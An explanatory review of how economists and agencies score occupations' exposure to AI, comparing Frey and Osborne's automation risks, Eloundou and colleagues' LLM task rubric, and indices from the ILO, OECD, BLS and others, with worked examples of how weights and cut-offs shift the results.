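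In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), Frey and Osborne take the argument about simplifying work further. They point out that electric street lighting replaced lamplighters by making their ladders unnecessary. Nobody had to build a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. Someone who had assessed the lamplighter's job task by task would have concluded that it was safe, and the same goes for elevator operators and switchboard operators.

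This objection applies to any estimate that starts from a list of existing tasks, including the newer estimates for LLMs. It also applies in part to Frey and Osborne's original labels, since their experts worked from O\*NET's task lists, although they allowed for some simplification. The objection is a reason to distrust low estimates, but it can't be used to calculate how many occupations could disappear this way.

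### How the scores compared with later employment

Coelli and Borland also tested whether the scores helped to explain which American occupations grew faster than others between 2013 and 2018. They did not expect the high-risk jobs to have disappeared, because Frey and Osborne had not forecast employment.

Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% over the five years, compared with 10.9% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The relationship was clearer when each occupation's full probability was used instead of the two groups. A risk of 100% rather than 0% was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

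But economists already sorted occupations as routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual, following Autor, Levy and Murnane. When Coelli and Borland added these categories, the effect of the Frey and Osborne scores fell to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The categories alone explained about 8% of the variation in growth between occupations, and the Frey and Osborne scores alone explained about 2%. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by around 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%.

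The scores seem to have had some predictive value mainly because, like the older categories, they rated office and sales jobs as risky. Frey and Osborne put 81% of routine cognitive employment at high risk but only 12% of non-routine cognitive employment. The scores did poorly where they departed from the older categories by giving many manual and service jobs a high risk. Personal care aides, for example, had a risk of 74%, but their employment nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

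The results suggest that the new method predicted which occupations would grow no better than one from 2003. They do not refute the claim that these jobs could technically be automated, because five years is a short test of a claim about the next "decade or two" and employment also depends on demand. Employers may hire more care aides because more people need care, regardless of what robots can do.

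The period also ended before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so it does not cover the chatbot's effects on employment. ChatGPT's arrival did test the low-risk end of Frey and Osborne's ranking. In 2013 they gave writers a 3.8% risk of automation, application software developers 4.2%, art directors 2.3% and architects 1.8%, because they assumed machines would struggle with creative and social tasks.

In their 2024 article, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated how much machines could soon do. Based on GPT-4 and other systems of the time, they concluded that AI was still limited by its lack of a body, its unreliability and its difficulty with truly original ideas. Frey told the Oxford Martin School that, without major breakthroughs, the bottlenecks they identified in 2013 should continue to hold back automation. Newer models have since gone well beyond GPT-4. Frey and Osborne had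 also changed their minds about some occupations. In 2013 they gave travel agents a risk of about 10%, but in 2024 they listed them among the occupations they expected to vanish.

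## Exposure to large language models

Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do a whole occupation. *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues, instead asked whether an LLM could halve the time a person needs for a single task with no loss of quality. The researchers had both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, judge this for the 19,265 tasks listed in O\*NET. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, was at the University of Pennsylvania.

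### The four labels

Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill at a laptop, using the most powerful LLM that OpenAI offered. The model could take in about 2,000 words at a time and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. The worker also had any software mentioned in the task and ordinary laptop equipment such as a microphone, but no other physical tools. The raters then gave each task one of four labels.

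| Label | When it applies | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | A chatbot cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Repairing products after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | A chatbot alone can halve the time | Translating, editing text, writing code |
| E2, exposure through added software | A chatbot alone cannot, but it is easy to imagine software built on an LLM that could | Searching a company's records, summarising documents of more than 2,000 words |
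| E3, exposure through images | An LLM could save significant time if it came with a system that reads and creates images | Reading text from PDFs, editing digital images |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for all their results, so "tool-dependent" covers both.

The halving test is all or nothing, so a task doesn't count as exposed if an LLM saves 40% of the time, and a 95% saving counts the same as a 50% saving. Eloundou and colleagues chose a fairly high threshold because they expected companies to adopt LLMs first where the gains were large and guessed that real savings would fall short of the raters' estimates. When they tried the rubric themselves, they found that a task usually passed if the LLM could do its core or nearly all of it, which brings "exposed" close to "AI can do it". But the raters judged short task descriptions, and nobody timed workers or checked any output.

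People and GPT-4 did the rating separately. The human raters were contractors with experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models, and the authors themselves. They mostly rated O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks, and the authors converted these ratings into task labels. The authors rated the activities that clearly needed physical work or dexterity. The contractors rated the rest, along with some individual tasks, including those with no matching activity. GPT-4 rated every task and was given the name of the task's occupation.

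### From labels to occupation scores

Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores for each occupation. If E1 is the share of its tasks with direct exposure and E2 is the share with tool-dependent exposure, then

alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha is meant as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound. Beta counts tool-dependent tasks at half weight because someone still has to invest in the software. When Eloundou and colleagues discuss exposure, they mean beta unless they say otherwise.

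Suppose an accounts clerk has ten tasks, all of which count equally.

| Label | The clerk's tasks |
|---|---|
| Direct (2 tasks) | Draft reminders to customers who pay late; rewrite a price list in plain language |
| Tool-dependent (4 tasks) | Match invoices to orders in the company's system; look up payment histories; summarise 30-page contracts; read figures from scanned receipts |
| Unexposed (4 tasks) | Sort the post; feed cheques into a machine; file paper records; greet visitors |

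Alpha is 2/10, or 0.2. Beta is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.4, and zeta is 6/10, or 0.6. The clerk's beta of 0.4 does not refer to four particular tasks, although papers often describe beta as a percentage of tasks. It also does not mean that AI would save the clerk 40% of the working day.

For most of their results, Eloundou and colleagues did not count all tasks equally. They gave O\*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. In an occupation with C core tasks and S supplemental tasks, the weights are

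core task: 2 / (2C + S)

supplemental task: 1 / (2C + S)

If the clerk's six exposed tasks are core and the four unexposed ones are supplemental, each core task has a weight of 2/16 and the scores rise to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the exposed tasks are supplemental and the unexposed ones are core, the scores fall to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43.

Doubling the weight of core tasks is a crude way to account for a task's importance. Eloundou and colleagues admit that ignoring the relative importance of tasks gives some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers, although using O\*NET's importance ratings did not change their overall findings much. Weighting tasks by working time can make a much bigger difference for a single occupation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that 37% of actuaries' tasks have high exposure, but that these tasks take up 89% of actuaries' time.

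### The national results

Averaged over all tasks, the people's and GPT-4's ratings gave similar totals.

| Tasks counted as exposed | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only (alpha) | 15% | 14% |
| Direct, plus half credit for tool-dependent (beta) | 31% | 35% |
| Direct and tool-dependent (zeta) | 47% | 56% |

These averages are the source of the often-quoted claims that LLMs alone could speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks, and that LLMs with added software could speed up between 47% and 56%. Each task on O\*NET's list counts once, so 15% of tasks does not mean 15% of the work Americans do.

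The estimates for workers do take employment into account. The 80% of workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and the 19% with at least half exposed are both calculated using beta. The invented clerk, with a beta of 0.4, would be in the 80% but not the 19%, even though an LLM with the right software could halve the time for six of the ten tasks. An occupation whose tasks were all tool-dependent would score exactly 0.5.

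With the same cut-off of one half, the human ratings put the share of exposed workers at 3% under alpha and up to 49% under zeta. In the 2024 version in *Science*, Eloundou and colleagues put the corresponding shares of jobs at roughly 1.8% and just over 46%.

The paper's title is a pun, because "GPT" also stands for general-purpose technology, a term economists use for inventions like the steam engine that spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Eloundou and colleagues argue that LLMs qualify. Their evidence that LLMs could spread widely is the 80% figure, and part of their evidence that LLMs will lead to other inventions is the large gap between alpha and zeta. The evidence for further inventions is weaker, because a rater could label a task E2 just because suitable software was easy to imagine.

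### Which occupations score highest

Exposure generally rises with pay, although many low-paid occupations score high and many well-paid ones score low. It also rises with the preparation a job requires, up to a point. O\*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by the education, experience and training they need.

| Preparation needed | Example | Average beta (human ratings) | Workers in occupations with beta above 0.5 |
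|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers | 0.06 | 0.0% |
| 3 to 12 months | Customer service representatives | 0.16 | 6.1% |
| 1 to 2 years | Electricians | 0.26 | 10.6% |
| 2 to 4 years | Graphic designers | 0.47 | 34.5% |
| 4 years or more | Lawyers | 0.43 | 26.5% |

Exposure to LLMs generally rises with pay and education, whereas Frey and Osborne found in 2013 that the risk of automation fell as pay and education rose. The main reason is that LLMs can't do physical work. Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations in which neither the human raters nor GPT-4 judged any task to be exposed, and nearly all of them are manual, such as dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers. Exposure tended to be higher in occupations that rely on writing and programming, and lower in those that rely on science and critical thinking.

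The human and GPT-4 ratings put different occupations at the top. These are the five highest by beta, with all tasks weighted equally.

| People's ratings | Beta | GPT-4's ratings | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 84.4% | Mathematicians | 100.0% |
| Writers and authors | 82.5% | Blockchain engineers | 97.1% |
| Interpreters and translators | 82.4% | Court reporters and simultaneous captioners | 96.4% |
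| Public relations specialists | 80.6% | Proofreaders and copy markers | 95.5% |
| Animal scientists | 77.8% | Correspondence clerks | 95.2% |

When tool-dependent tasks received full credit, people rated 15 occupations as completely exposed, while GPT-4 rated 86 that way, including accountants and journalists. Eloundou and colleagues caution that a high score does not necessarily mean AI could fully automate an occupation's tasks.

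### How far people and GPT-4 agreed

People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a chatbot alone would be enough (the E1 label) for 80.8% of tasks. Both said no for about 85% of tasks, so two raters who picked tasks at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between people's and GPT-4's answers was only 0.22. The published figures imply that both chose E1 for only about 5% of tasks, roughly a third of the tasks that people gave it to. The averages of 15% and 14% are close, but they come largely from different tasks, so they do little to confirm each other.

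The two agreed much better on whether a task had any exposure, direct or tool-dependent. They gave the same answer for 82.1% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. Zeta is therefore a more consistent measure than alpha, even though it depends on software that raters had to imagine.

Some of this agreement resulted from the study's method. Eloundou and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of their own labels, and they had also produced some of the human ratings. They found that GPT-4's answers changed with the wording and order of the instructions. With a slightly different prompt, its average beta for 750 occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the human ratings. They write that no set of ratings should count as the "definitive ground truth".

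Later researchers found larger differences between models. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026) tested three newer models with the same rubric and tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix mental and physical work.

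Even a single model can label the same task inconsistently. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, asked models to label tasks without giving them any evidence about what AI can do. When they changed only the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, the label changed for more than a fifth of the tasks. When they supplied news articles, research abstracts and details of the workplace, along with instructions for reasoning about them, it changed for less than 1.6%. Stable labels can still be wrong if the articles exaggerate what AI can do.

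### Negotiations, prescriptions and restaurant bookings

Eloundou and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble with the same kinds of task, and the rubric includes worked examples of some of these tasks.

Meetings and negotiations are hard to label because an LLM would save time only if several people changed their habits. The rubric labels negotiating a contract as E2 because each party could write down its position and have an LLM resolve the dispute. But the rubric also says that a task requiring a high degree of human interaction should get E0. A purchasing manager can't halve negotiating time if the supplier insists on meeting in person. The label depends on whether the rater thinks of the task as exchanging positions or as dealing with a person.

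Other tasks are hard to label because a law or social norm calls for human judgement. The rubric labels prescribing allergy medication E2 because an LLM can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a person still has to make the final decision. The label fits poorly, since E2 is supposed to mean that an LLM would need extra software to halve the time a task takes, and no software can remove the need for the doctor's decision. It would make more sense to ask how long that decision takes. If a doctor spends eight minutes on notes and paperwork and two minutes deciding, an LLM could halve the total time even though the doctor still makes the decision.

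Court reporters are a similar case. Richmond (2026) points out in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, that they rank among the most exposed occupations in some measures, but that most jurisdictions legally require a person to certify each transcript. GPT-4's 96% could still be right as an estimate of time saved, because a reporter might check and certify a machine-made transcript in less than half the time. The legal requirement means courts would still need court reporters, though perhaps fewer of them.

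The third difficulty is that older software may already do the task. The rubric labels booking a restaurant table as E2, even though its explanation notes that online booking services exist and that it is unclear what an LLM would add. Suppose a booking takes ten minutes by phone, two minutes on a website, and one minute if an LLM-based assistant uses the website. The assistant takes half as long as using the website directly, so the task passes the test, even though the LLM saves only one minute and the website had already saved eight. A rater who compares the assistant with the phone call instead would credit the LLM with all nine minutes.

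Beta gives a task half a point whether the obstacle is missing software, a supplier who wants to meet, or a doctor who has to sign.

The rubric also includes a very generous example of direct exposure (E1), a computer scientist's task of applying "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology. The rubric's reason is that an LLM can learn the theory during training. But knowing the theory is only part of inventing something, and it is hard to believe that a chatbot from early 2023 could have halved the time for the whole task. A rater who followed this example would probably overrate other expert work too.

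### Raters who did not know the jobs

Eloundou and colleagues say the subjectivity of their labels is a fundamental limitation. Their raters knew what LLMs could do but did not come from a wide range of occupations, so they may have misjudged how well an LLM would perform in unfamiliar work. Most of the time, the raters did not know which occupation an activity belonged to, so they could not tell a casino cashier's transactions from an online merchant's. The researchers collected extra labels for the tasks with the most disagreement, but they say that good labels would require people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

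Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, asked people who did the jobs almost the same question. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. Each worker judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needs for each of six tasks typical of their occupation. On average, the workers thought it could do so for about 37% of the tasks.

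This suggests that Eloundou and colleagues' raters did not simply imagine large savings. It does not confirm their national average of 15%, because Humlum and Vestergaard chose occupations that already had some direct exposure according to the same kind of rating. The workers were also partly guessing, since many had never used ChatGPT for work and they were uncertain or very uncertain about roughly half of their answers.

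Workers in the same occupation also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points in the share of tasks they thought ChatGPT could speed up this much. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between their jobs. When asked about themselves instead of an average worker, they lowered the share to about 32%, often because they considered themselves more skilled or worried about mistakes. They were also about twice as likely to say experts would save less time as to say experts would save more. The rubric assumes an average worker, so it may overstate the savings for a firm with mostly experienced staff.

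### Labels from 2023 in use in 2026

Eloundou and colleagues' raters assumed some limits that no longer exist. In 2023, they labeled a task E2 if it required reading a document longer than 2,000 words or finding recent facts on the internet. General-purpose chatbots can now do both without extra software. The invented clerk's contract summaries would move from tool-dependent to direct exposure, raising alpha from 0.2 to 0.3 and beta from 0.4 to 0.45. Zeta would stay at 0.6 because the task already counted in full. It would rise only if AI could speed up one of the clerk's four unexposed tasks.

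In their 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues used newer models and a rubric that assumes an AI agent instead of a 2023 chatbot. Six of the seven models labeled more tasks E1, or directly exposed, than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it gave that label to 13.5% of tasks. But they gave the E2 and E3 labels to only 12% to 24% of tasks, compared with GPT-4's 41.4%, because they were much less likely to rate a task as exposed based on software that doesn't exist yet. In the version of the index that also accounts for how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Mouchel and colleagues changed the models, the rubric and the instructions at the same time, so these differences do not show how much AI improved.

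Many researchers still use the original labels. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) use them as the main measure of exposure in their study of unemployment, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* uses the scores based on GPT-4's ratings. Richmond also uses the 2023 measure but argues that exposure alone is "too blunt" to identify which jobs AI will disrupt first.

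Labels that describe the AI of early 2023 may be right for a study of what happened to workers that year, but they are a poor guide to which workers need help in 2026. Lund and colleagues found that policy studies keep using them for such questions, often without the original authors' warnings. The labels also describe American occupations, so researchers elsewhere first have to match them to their own country's classification. According to Lund and colleagues, this limited Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark to occupations with a clean match.

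## Other ways of scoring occupations and how far they agree

Eloundou and colleagues had raters judge whether an LLM could halve the time a task takes. Other researchers have linked AI to jobs using the abilities each job requires, the wording of patents or AI test results. Several of these measures are older than ChatGPT, and official bodies have since added their own indices.

### Crowd ratings, abilities and patents

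In 2018, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock measured how suitable work is for machine learning, the kind of AI that learns from data. They hired people through a crowdsourcing website to rate 2,069 of O\*NET's detailed work activities on 23 points, such as whether enough data exist and whether a computer can read the output. High-stakes activities got lower scores. Steele and Cruz (2026) explain in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that the 2018 researchers weighted all 23 points equally and averaged the ratings for each task and then for each occupation. The scores range from 1 (not suitable) to 5 (highly suitable).

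The resulting scores vary little between occupations. They run from 2.83 to 3.91, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and mechanical drafters and morticians score highest. The equal weights probably contribute to this, because changing the answer on one point from 5 to 1 lowers an activity's score by only 4/23, or about 0.17, even if the obstacle it reflects makes automation impossible.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from human abilities. O\*NET rates how much each occupation relies on 52 of them, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. The researchers picked ten fast-improving uses of AI, including translation and image recognition, and asked 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, whether each use was relevant to each ability. The answers gave every ability an exposure score. An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

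occupation's exposure = sum of (ability's weight × ability's exposure) / sum of weights

The weights reflect how important and how prevalent each ability is in the occupation. Suppose oral comprehension has an exposure of 0.8 and arm-hand steadiness 0.2. A job with weights of 4 and 1 on these abilities scores 0.68, and a job with the weights reversed scores 0.32. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries rank near the top, and dancers near the bottom.

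Webb (2020) compared AI patents with O\*NET's task descriptions instead of asking people what AI can do. He extracted verb-noun pairs from the patents' titles and looked for similar pairs in the tasks. A patent called "Method for detecting defects" would match a task that involves detecting flaws in a product. An occupation scores higher when more of the patents' pairs appear in its tasks, and frequent and important tasks count for more. Wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians score highest.

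The weakness of this method is that a patent doesn't show that an invention works well or that anyone uses it. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) points out that many patented technologies never reach commercial scale, and that much of the most important AI has no patent. Steele and Cruz suspect that inventors can patent robots and scientific instruments more easily than software built around an LLM, which would explain why Webb's scores are higher for engineering and physical work.

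None of these three measures separates automation from augmentation. A high score means that AI is relevant to the work, whether it would replace the worker or help them.

### Indices from official bodies

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, published a refined global index in 2025 with Poland's National Research Institute. According to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), the index draws on nearly 30,000 job descriptions and combines worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which reuses the scores, reports that they cover 3,265 task entries in 427 occupations and that each occupation's score is the average of its task scores.

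An occupation's average score doesn't show how much its task scores vary. If AI could do five of an occupation's ten tasks completely and none of the others, the occupation would have the same average as one in which AI could do half of every task. The ILO therefore groups occupations by both the average and the variation of their task scores, and its highest category is for occupations whose tasks nearly all score high.

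The ILO found that one in four jobs worldwide is in an exposed occupation. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. The highest exposure category covers 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's, largely because more women do clerical work. The ILO gives each task a single score that does not separate automation from augmentation. It expects AI to transform most exposed jobs rather than replace them, because few consist entirely of tasks AI can fully automate.

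The ILO's index gives an occupation the same score in every country, so its gap in exposure between rich and poor countries comes from the mix of jobs people do. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) let scores vary by country. They had a Google model judge, for 18,797 O\*NET tasks in each of 124 countries, whether current technology could take over or reorganise a substantial part of the task at acceptable quality and cost. The technology includes robots and conventional software as well as AI. The share of exposed tasks runs from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of task labels are exposed under American conditions but not under local ones.

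The Atlas separates automation from augmentation. In every country, more tasks are open only to automation than only to augmentation, but in roughly half of the exposed tasks either could happen, depending on how firms organise the work. The results should be treated with caution because one model produced all 2.3 million labels from an American task list. Still, the country-specific scores predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries that the researchers had left out when fitting their prediction model.

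In 2026, the OECD introduced an index that compares AI's level with the level an occupation requires in each of nine domains, including language, social interaction, vision and manipulation. OECD experts had already rated AI on five-level scales in these domains and had put the systems of the time between levels 2 and 3. A small total gap means high exposure. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports a gap of 0.8 for office and administrative support, the smallest of any major group, and 6.4 for community and social service jobs, the largest.

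Billing clerks have a gap at or near zero, meaning that AI roughly matches everything their job demands. This conflicts with their O\*NET task list, which includes clearing equipment jams and feeding cheques into a machine. Production work has the second-smallest gap and food preparation the third, though most manual work has near-zero exposure in LLM exposure scores. One likely reason is that a job with modest requirements in most domains has little room for a gap. The index does not measure whether AI would replace workers or help them, and the OECD does not offer it as a prediction of job losses.

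The European Commission's index, described in *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), links 352 AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) to 14 cognitive abilities, then to 108 tasks and 127 occupations. It weights each benchmark by how much AI research deals with it. Exposure rose exponentially for all groups of workers in Europe between 2008 and 2024, and was higher in skilled occupations than in elementary ones. Because of the weights, some of that rise reflects growth in research, which may outpace what AI can do at work. The index is also a poor guide to whether AI would automate or augment work, because it is built from abilities that people use whether or not AI assists them.

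In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) classified 831 occupations as having low, moderate, high or very high exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do: Felten's ability scores, Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and ratings that GPT-3.5 produced using their 2023 framework. The other two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

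BLS converted each source's scores into percentile ranks, from 0 to 1. For each occupation, it took the median rank of the three theoretical sources and the median of the two usage sources, then used a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians. TechInformed counted 206 occupations in the top category, about a quarter of the total. They include customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to fall 5% by 2035, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow nearly 4%. BLS states that its categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation.

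Percentile ranks also remove information about the absolute level of exposure. If AI improved and every occupation's score doubled, the ranks and categories would stay the same. They can help a student compare two careers, but they can't be used to work out what share of jobs AI could do.

### How closely the measures agree

Epoch AI compared measures published before 2023 and found that those focused on AI agreed very little. The closest pair, Brynjolfsson's suitability scores and an early version of Felten's, shared only 8% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.28. The other AI-focused pairs were uncorrelated. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) similarly found that a wider set of scores explained an average of 11% of each other's variance.

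Steele and Cruz compared seven measures, including one they built from Claude and ChatGPT usage. The table combines their lists of top occupations with the ILO brief's correlations between exposure and wages.

| Measure | Two most exposed occupations | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Mechanical drafters, morticians | −0.07 |
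| Webb | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians | 0.27 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | 0.54 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Telephone operators, telemarketers | 0.42 |

For Eloundou and colleagues, Steele and Cruz had GPT-4 separately rate how much of each task an LLM could fully automate. Across tasks, this score correlated at about 0.94 with beta, the score for speeding work up. The difference between halving the time a task takes and doing all of it matters a great deal to the worker, but GPT-4's ratings apparently reflected little of it.

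The three oldest measures, by Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Webb, agreed little with each other or with later ones. The newer measures agree better. Eloundou's and Felten's were among the closest pairs, though Eloundou's rates 19,000 tasks and Felten's rates 52 abilities. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* puts the correlation between LLM exposure and Felten's scores at 0.83, so they share about 69% of their variance. Epoch AI found almost no agreement among measures from before LLMs. It could not include Eloundou's scores because the data weren't public at the time, so its finding would be misleading as a description of the newer measures.

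The newer measures all rank office and professional work above manual work. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) instead scored occupations by their exposure to robots, and its ranking correlates negatively with the language-model measures. Averaging the two kinds of measure would put many occupations in the middle, including some that are highly exposed to one technology and barely exposed to the other.

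### Why college teachers rank both first and last

College teachers rank very differently on different measures of exposure. In 2023, Felten, Raj and Seamans recalculated their index for language models alone, and according to the ILO's brief, college teachers of English, foreign languages, history and law were among the most exposed occupations. Webb's patent scores, as Epoch AI lists them, put college instructors among the least exposed. The OECD's figures are closer to Webb's, with a gap of 5.8 for education occupations, larger than for almost any other group.

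An index that links language models to language abilities gives history lecturers a high score, because giving lectures, marking essays and advising students depend almost entirely on understanding and using language. The score would be the same if an LLM could only help to draft lecture notes. Webb gives them a low score, probably because few inventors had patented ways of lecturing or marking essays, and the patents he used predate generative AI. The OECD compares AI with everything the job requires, including judgement and an understanding of other people, where AI still falls well short.

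These results are compatible, because a lecturer could use an LLM in most parts of the job and still be hard to replace. Steele and Cruz's usage data support this. In August 2025, teaching was one of the more common uses of Claude, and one of the few activities in which people asked for help more often than they handed the work over. The rankings contradict each other only if readers take all of them as the chance that AI will replace the lecturer.

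### Shared labels and shared errors

Agreement between measures is weak evidence that they are accurate if they are likely to make the same errors. Garg and colleagues warn that this can happen across models and prompts. Four of the six measures compared in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) come from different LLMs applying Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. If the rubric overstates how exposed some kind of task is to AI, all four are likely to overstate it too.

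The BLS categories have the same problem. They use the median of three theoretical sources, two of which use the 2023 rubric. If an occupation ranks at 0.80 and 0.85 on those two and at 0.30 on Felten's, the median is 0.80, and it would still be 0.80 if Felten's rank were zero. The Claude usage measure also depends on the rubric, because it counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings suggest that an LLM could speed it up. The correlation of 0.64 that Mouchel and colleagues report between the 2023 scores and observed Claude use is therefore partly a result of how the usage measure is defined.

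Researchers also tend to choose which agreement between scores to count as support for their methods. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) treats a high correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' scores as validation of using AI to label tasks. The index correlates negatively with three older ones, including Felten's and Frey and Osborne's, but its author does not take this as a reason to doubt the method.

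Even independent measures could agree because they all detect office work. Steele and Cruz cite Lambert and Schindler (2026), who found a correlation of 0.7 between jobs that people can do remotely and jobs that generative AI can do. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested its exposure index on a survey of 5,762 workers. Workers at the 75th percentile of exposure were 23 percentage points more likely to use AI than those at the 25th, but they were also 24 points more likely to use one kind of ordinary information software. Adjusting for the other workplace technologies people used reduced the gap in AI use to 15 points. The index therefore picks up something specific to AI, but also a good deal of general technology use.

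Measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo studied American job adverts from 2010 to 2018 using separate measures by Webb, Felten and Brynjolfsson, which barely correlate with one another. On each measure, companies whose work was more exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs, although the result was less robust for Brynjolfsson's. Each measure may have captured a different part of what AI could do at the time.

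Measures that rank occupations similarly can still disagree about how much work is exposed. Steele and Cruz's scores have a correlation of 0.89 with Anthropic's measure of Claude use, partly because both use Claude data. But the average occupation scores 23.6% on Steele and Cruz's measure and 8% on Anthropic's. Steele and Cruz take a simple average of a score based on Claude data and one based on ChatGPT data, and most of the gap comes from the ChatGPT score, which averages 32.7%. The ChatGPT data cover only 41 broad kinds of activity, not separate tasks, and every occupation scores between 27% and 40% on them. The Claude score averages 14.5%, still above Anthropic's 8%. One reason is that Anthropic's researchers count tasks with little or no recorded use as zero, while Steele and Cruz give tasks with no recorded use 5%, because they think AI could offer useful tips for almost anything, even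 repairing a kitchen sink.

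## How definitions and weights set the percentage

Mouchel and colleagues used the labels that GPT-4 gave to O\*NET's tasks in 2023 to calculate the share of American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. They got results as different as 4% and 57% by varying the weight on tool-dependent tasks from 0 to 1. The usual weight is one half.

| Weight on tool-dependent tasks | Workers in occupations above 0.5 | Share of workers | Average score across workers |
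|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 4% | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 8% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 28% | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 47% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 57% | 0.56 |

The average score rises by about 0.1 at each step, because the same tasks get a little more credit each time. The number of workers above the cut-off rises less evenly, by 5 million at the first step and about 25 million at each of the next two.

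The accounts clerk from the earlier example shows why. Two of the clerk's ten tasks are directly exposed and four are tool-dependent, so with a weight of *w* the clerk's score is

0.2 + 0.4 × w

Accounts clerks score 0.496 at a weight of 0.74 and 0.504 at a weight of 0.76. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so if the cutoff is 0.5 and 400,000 people work as accounts clerks, raising the weight from 0.74 to 0.76 adds all 400,000 to the national total, even though neither their work nor the AI has changed.

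The wording of the cut-off can change the percentage. An occupation that scores exactly 0.5 counts under a rule of "at least half" but not under "more than half". Eloundou and colleagues describe their figure of 19% of workers both ways.

### New labels for the same tasks

Mouchel and colleagues also replaced the labels. They had seven AI models from six developers rate all 18,796 task entries in O\*NET, using the rubric that assumes a 2026 software agent. Each model rated every task twice. The first time, it had only the rubric and descriptions of the task and occupation. The second time, it also had up to five passages from a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, and six survey results about the occupation, such as how often people talk face to face. In this second round, it also had to split the task into two to five parts and label the whole task according to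 the part that takes the most time.

The additions lowered the scores. At a weight of one half, the models' average ratings put 69.0 million workers (53%) in occupations scoring above 0.5 without the additions and 39.0 million (30%) with them. Mouchel and colleagues introduced the passages, the survey results and the instructions together, so they can't tell which caused the drop. The instructions alone could explain much of it. For example, if AI can write up a building inspection but a person has to walk round the site, the whole task scores zero under the rule about the longest part.

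A lower number is not necessarily more accurate. Mouchel and colleagues used another research team's classification to check how well the scores separated desk tasks from physical tasks. Given one task of each kind, the ratings without the additions put the desk task higher about 92% of the time, compared with about 89% for the ratings with the additions and 82% for the 2023 labels. The additions did bring the occupation scores closer to the record of what people do with Claude, raising the correlation from 0.60 to 0.66. In their earlier paper, Mouchel and colleagues reported that human and AI judges preferred the label based on evidence in over 72% of the cases where the two versions differed. This preference is weaker support, because a label that comes with news articles is likely to look more convincing whether or not it is right.

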